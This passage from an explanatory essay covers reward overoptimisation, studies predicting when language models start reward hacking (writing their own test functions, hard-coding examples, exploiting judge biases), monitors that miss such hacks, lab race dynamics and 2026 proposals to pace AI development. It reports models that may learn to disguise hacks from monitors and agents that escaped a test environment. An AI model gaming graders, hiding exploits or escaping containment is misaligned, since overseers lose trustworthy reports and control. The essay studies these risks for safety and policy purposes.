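If the log is large enough, the chosen policy is at least as good as the original with a probability the developer sets, such as 95%. The guarantee holds even if the predictions in step 3 are wrong, because the logged rewards correct them.

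Suppose the parcel company has a log of 1,000 replies, one of which promises a refund, and the predictions in step 3 simply copy the critic's scores. With enough extra samples to make the other estimates exact, the rule gives these results:

| n | Rounds of best-of-4 | Estimated gain | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.45 | −1.03 |
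| 1,024 | 5 | −0.38 | −4.59 |

The best choice is n = 64, but the rule picks n = 16. At n = 64, the estimate depends heavily on the single refund promise, which the method has to multiply by 62. This caution lowers the company's average true value by about 0.09.

However, the rule shares a weakness with the bound based on correlations, because more than a third of logs of this size would contain no refund promise. With such a log, the rule would rely on the critic's score for refund promises and choose n = 1,024, and the true average would fall to −0.28. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds as the log grows, but the rule can fail when an exploit is rare unless the log is large enough to include several examples.

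Large values of n need large logs in any case. If the estimate relied only on the weighting in step 2, a log of 1,000 answers would provide about as much information on best-of-256 as eight answers drawn from best-of-256 itself.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with three language models and two reward models. In one combination, the reward model's scores kept rising with n, but large n reduced accuracy. Always using n = 256 often did harm in that case. Choosing the n with the highest estimated reward did much better, and the rule based on lower bounds made the fewest harmful choices. The guarantee covers only average reward, so a policy could satisfy it while making a rare disaster more likely.

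### Predicting the onset of reward hacking

A developer has to choose a cap before there is anything to measure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict when reward hacking will take over in a training run that hasn't started. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the grader.

The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problems, problem order and training settings. They produced over 19 million outputs and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In most runs, the instructions mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it. The model could write its own version, and the grader gave full reward if the code passed either the real tests or the model's own. In the other runs, the model could earn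 full reward by passing only the examples printed in the problem, for instance by hard-coding their answers.

The simulator does not train a language model. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else, and repeats three operations:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws the recipe's number of outputs for each problem from the three probabilities.
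3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch, according to which outputs earned more reward than others on the same problem.

The third operation uses effects learned from real runs, such as how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on another. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe. They then measured the larger model's behaviour before training and simulated each of eight new recipes 100 times.

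The simulator's predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. As a baseline, the researchers ran every recipe ten times and used five runs to predict the median of the other five, which gave an average error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onset, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Leaving that recipe out would raise the average errors to about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the baseline.

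The 23.5% figure measures how much runs of the same recipe vary. The runs differed only through chance in sampling and training, yet the median of five could easily differ by a quarter from the median of five more. When the problems most prone to hacking came last, the average difference was 45%. A developer who sees one run go 200 steps without hacking can't assume that the next run will.

The onset of hacking also shifted when the researchers changed the training recipe, including the learning rate. Sampling more outputs per problem could make hacking start earlier, since a rare hack is then more likely to appear and be rewarded. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because the model rarely solves the hard problems left for the end, so hacks face less competition from correct solutions. The starting model's hacking rate predicted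 onset poorly, and some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach it. A fixed number of steps that was safe for one recipe may therefore be too many for another, even with the same model, problems and grader.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen hand-designed problem orders and chose four. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders, so the models could train for almost twice as long. Before then, they also produced about 5% more correct solutions without hacking.

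Unlike the 400-step cap in *DeepSeek-R1*, a cap based on such a simulation can change with the recipe. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The simulator also needs about a million outputs from the starting model, but the same outputs can be reused for every recipe that starts from that model.

The definition of onset is a poor basis for a safety limit, though, because by the time half of all outputs are hacks, the model has been learning to hack for a while. A developer could set the threshold at 1% instead, but the reported accuracy applies only to the 50% threshold. A cap also has to allow for runs that reach onset early. The researchers predicted the step that 80% of runs pass before onset, but at that step one run in five would already be hacking half the time. The simulator did only slightly better than five real runs on this measure.

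### Onset with different biases

The same training settings can lead to very different onsets when the judge has a different flaw. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, testing four biases in the judge one at a time. They defined onset as the step by which the bonus had clearly separated the total score from the quality score and the rewarded feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

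| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Phrases of blessing | – | No hacking |
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
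| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health advice | A set format | – | No hacking |

Features that correlated with good answers early in training took over sooner, perhaps because training rewarded them along with quality. A cap of 100 steps would have ended training hundreds of steps before self-praise took over, but too late to prevent two of the biases in health advice. A real judge has many biases at once, and the developer doesn't know which one the model will learn to exploit first.

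Once hacking began, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every case except the set format. A developer who checks every few hundred steps could therefore miss the whole change.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the onset of hacking from training records, without access to the separate quality score. Their best agent compared early and late outputs, formed a hypothesis about the exploit and narrowed down when it began. Its estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step on its own, raised no alarm in three of the six runs with hacking. But the agent had the complete record, including outputs from long after onset. A monitor that has to stop a run in progress has only the early part, so it would probably need longer to notice the change.

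### Exploits that no detector flags

In these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Wang and colleagues planted the biases, and Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes and had the real tests. Even so, their labels missed some cases. Where the examples were visible, an output counted as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every other test, so code that hard-coded the examples and passed one more test by luck was labelled "other". The simulator can predict only the kinds of hacking that someone has labelled, so it could not forecast when an unknown exploit would begin.

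Deng and colleagues note that models may learn to disguise their hacks when developers include a monitor in the reward. Using the monitor only to decide when to stop puts less pressure on the model to do this, because the monitor's verdicts don't enter the gradient. But developers still select for undetected hacking if they change the recipe and try again after every alarm. If half of all runs end in hacking and a detector catches 90% of those without false alarms, about 9% of the runs that pass will contain hacking that the detector missed.

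Rare exploits are hard to see even with a perfect detector. The default recipe in *SimHack* samples 256 outputs per step, so a hack that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about once every 39 steps. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, the developer still needs the cap based on Mᵏ.

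## Pressure to run more rounds

A cap can only help if the developer keeps to it even when another round would raise the score. A company that sets a limit of three rounds but runs six because a rival has released a better model loses the protection the limit was supposed to give.

### What longer training gains

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model gains from longer reinforcement learning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The pass rate on held-out problems followed the curve

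share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computation spent, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, twice C_mid achieves 67% of the gain, four times achieves 80% and eight times achieves 89%.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, 3.5 times as many as an earlier study of prolonged training, and used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. Before deciding whether to stop, a developer can therefore estimate how much accuracy they would give up by capping the run.

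The curve of score against computation flattens but never turns down, so it gives no reason other than expense to stop at any particular point. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), even the flattening usually appears only at budgets far beyond those of most training runs. Before then, each doubling of computation adds roughly the same amount to the score.

Each of these equal gains takes twice as much computation as the one before, but developers have quickly increased the amount they use. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on human examples, used 100,000 GPU-hours for this training, only 3.75% of its pre-training computation. Using equal computation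 for both stages would have meant about 27 times as much reinforcement learning.

These returns come from tasks with an answer key, where a higher reward nearly always means a better answer. A learned critic's scores can keep rising after overoptimisation has begun, so a developer who sees only those scores will still seem to have a reason to run more rounds.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between running three rounds and six. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the incentive, and each entry is what the developer making the choice receives.

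| Choice | The other stops at three | The other runs six |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at three | 5 | 1 |
| Run six | 7 | 3 |

Each developer earns 2 more by running six rounds, whatever the other does. If both run six, each gets 3, but each would have gotten 5 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same comparison to the leading AI companies.

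A larger shared danger doesn't necessarily stop developers from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe hits everyone. In the model, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. A developer that expects its rival to race would suffer the catastrophe even if it waited, and would also lose the race.

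### More competitors and more information

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a more detailed race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. Stopping after fewer rounds corresponds to a higher s.

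The model is easy to solve if a developer gains nothing from a rival's victory and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose first that all developers know each other's capabilities. If the leader has 0.8 and the runner-up 0.7, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.1 to win, because the runner-up could beat it at any higher level by abandoning precautions. The winner's safety level equals its lead in capability, which averages 1/(n + 1) among n developers.

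If developers don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, each chooses s = 1/n. A small reduction in s raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount, which exactly offsets the greater risk of disaster when s is 1/n.

| Developers | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

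Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise concluded that extra competitors can raise the risk and that knowledge of capabilities raises it too. If inspectors publish each company's test scores, a company with a narrow lead can see how far it must cut caution to stay ahead. Inspectors can avoid revealing this by reporting only whether each company kept its limit.

The percentages aren't forecasts. Second place is worth nothing in this version, while real AI companies can earn a lot with the second-best model. The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) measures a race in development rounds. Unsafe developers move faster and safe ones pay an extra cost, but only the unsafe developer bears the risk of disaster. That risk gives the developer a private reason for caution, which is missing when the harm falls on everyone.

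### Reasons to stop anyway

Customers may punish overoptimisation. If a model starts repeating itself or giving wrong answers, the company loses money and has a strong reason to return to an earlier version. But customers can punish only the faults they notice. In the parcel example, they give high ratings to promises of refunds the company doesn't owe, and almost none of them would see a one-in-a-million disaster.

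Dissatisfied customers also need a better product to switch to. Suppose customers leave a developer who runs six rounds if a more careful rival exists, which reduces the lone racer's payoff from 7 to 4. A developer whose rival stops early then earns more by stopping too, 5 instead of 4. If both run six rounds, customers have no better product to choose, so the payoffs stay at 3 and neither developer gains by stopping alone. Both stopping and both running six are now stable outcomes, and a developer who trusts the other to stop will also stop.

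*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma more generally, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. I find this persuasive as a criticism of assuming the payoffs, but the developers still have to find out what their rivals will do.

Liability could also make extra rounds unprofitable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has argued for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of an approval regime. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

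In the original game, liability removes the temptation to run six rounds if it adds an expected cost of more than 2. This works poorly for very large harms because a company can't pay more than it has. If the extra rounds carry a 1% chance of harm worth 1,000, the expected harm is 10. But a company with assets of 100 faces an expected bill of only 1, which is less than 2, so it still gains by running them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep existing liability but considers it insufficient alone. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the incentives aren't aligned.

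An agreement between developers can work if they expect to compete over many models and can detect cheating. Suppose both stop at three rounds until one detects the other cheating, and then both run six on every later model. Cheating raises the cheater's payoff by 2 per model until it is detected and lowers it by 2 per model afterward. If detection takes one model, keeping the agreement is better for any developer that values the next model's payoff at least half as much as the present one's. If that value is 0.9, the agreement holds even when cheating stays hidden for six models, but not seven. It fails much sooner if a developer thinks that winning once would end the competition.

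Developers don't always choose speed, at least for delays of a few weeks. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, according to Axios. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a substantial cost when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

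The leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Evading a limit on rounds

Even a legal limit on the number of rounds would be easy to evade. The simplest way is to take larger steps, since one round of best-of-1,024 has the same effect as five rounds of best-of-4.

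A developer could also redefine a round. In one arrangement that Khatri and colleagues tested, the model writes a large batch of answers and training then makes eight updates from it. If each batch counts as one round, 7,400 updates make only 925 rounds. Khatri and colleagues found it more efficient to send updated weights continuously to the machines writing answers, even partway through an answer. Several successive policies may then contribute to a single answer, so no clear boundary separates one round from the next.

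Other methods move the improvement outside the count:

- After three rounds, the company trains a fresh network to copy the latest policy, calls the result a new starting policy and runs three more.
- It trains a policy within the cap, then adds best-of-n sampling when the model answers customers, which involves no training at all.

A company might do either for ordinary engineering reasons. A regulator would then have to decide whether the limit applied to one training run, one product, or everything descended from the original demonstrator.

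### What an outside evaluator could check

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Training code and complete logs | Larger steps or a different definition |
| Computation | Reliable records of chip use | A more efficient method or a larger model |
| Distance from a reference policy | Both models' probabilities for the same answers | A reference policy that earlier training has already changed |
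| Test results | Access to the finished model | Training on similar tests |

Computation is probably the easiest to check without the developer's full cooperation, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But it is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the smaller one with one-sixth the reinforcement learning computation. In the same study, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 52% to 61%. A fixed limit on computation would therefore allow more improvement each time methods got better.

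Distance from a reference policy is closer to what matters for the safety argument. The evaluator can estimate this distance as a KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging the logarithm of each answer's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference. If these logarithms have a standard deviation of 5 nats, 10,000 answers give a standard error of 0.05 nats. The reference has to be the original imitation policy, so the developer would have to deposit a copy or a digital fingerprint of it before training.

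This check still misses rare outcomes, because they can become far more common with almost no change in KL divergence. To rely on the bound of Mᵏ, the evaluator has to verify the procedure that produced the policy. This is simplest when the developer leaves the starting model unchanged and uses best-of-n at deployment, because the evaluator then needs to confirm only the model's weights and the value of n.

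Tests of the finished model measure harmful behaviour directly and require no theory about rounds, but they have the same difficulty with rare events. I would use computation to decide which runs to inspect, and distance and tests to judge the results. A count of rounds is useful only alongside the step size and the developer's definition of a round.

Most of these checks require access to weights and training records. Amodei has proposed that companies give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

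### Pacing successive generations of models

The main proposals of 2026 concern a different kind of round, in which each AI model helps researchers build the next. Each of these generations may include thousands of the training rounds discussed so far, and limiting the pace of generations wouldn't limit the number of training rounds within each one.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress from automation (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,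 notes that they asked for mechanisms for coordination to be prepared and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

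A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, even if training took no time. Neither wait would limit how much better each generation could be, so companies might respond with fewer, larger jumps. They might also release a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Training has the same two problems, since a cap on rounds doesn't limit the size of each step and a limit on step size doesn't limit the total change.

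Competition explains why Amodei wants a law. If companies are only a few months apart, a company that waits 90 days on its own could lose most of its lead. If they all have to wait, their order stays roughly the same. That argument applies only to companies under the same law. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Critics disagree about whether the plan asks for too much or too little. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and modify. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already responded to the September essay by objecting that the industry shouldn't police itself and that Amodei's own company was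 winning the race. Legislation with independent inspectors would answer the first objection better than voluntary commitments do.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but considers 60 to 90 days too short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

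| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

According to the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A delay can therefore be expensive for the company but slow progress very little. Lifland would rather limit how much computation companies use for AI research, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

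OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a policy closer to a stopping rule. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, developers would have shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The policy's value would depend on the quality of that proof, just as the value of early stopping depends on the quality of the tests used to decide when to stop a training run.

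The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting step size. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger rules.

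Limiting capability growth avoids the problem of counting generations, but someone has to choose the tests that measure growth, and companies would have a reason to score badly on them. Inputs such as computation are easier to measure, but the same input produces more capability as methods improve, so the regulator would have to keep tightening the limit. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is enough time for six more generations with a 90-day wait between them.
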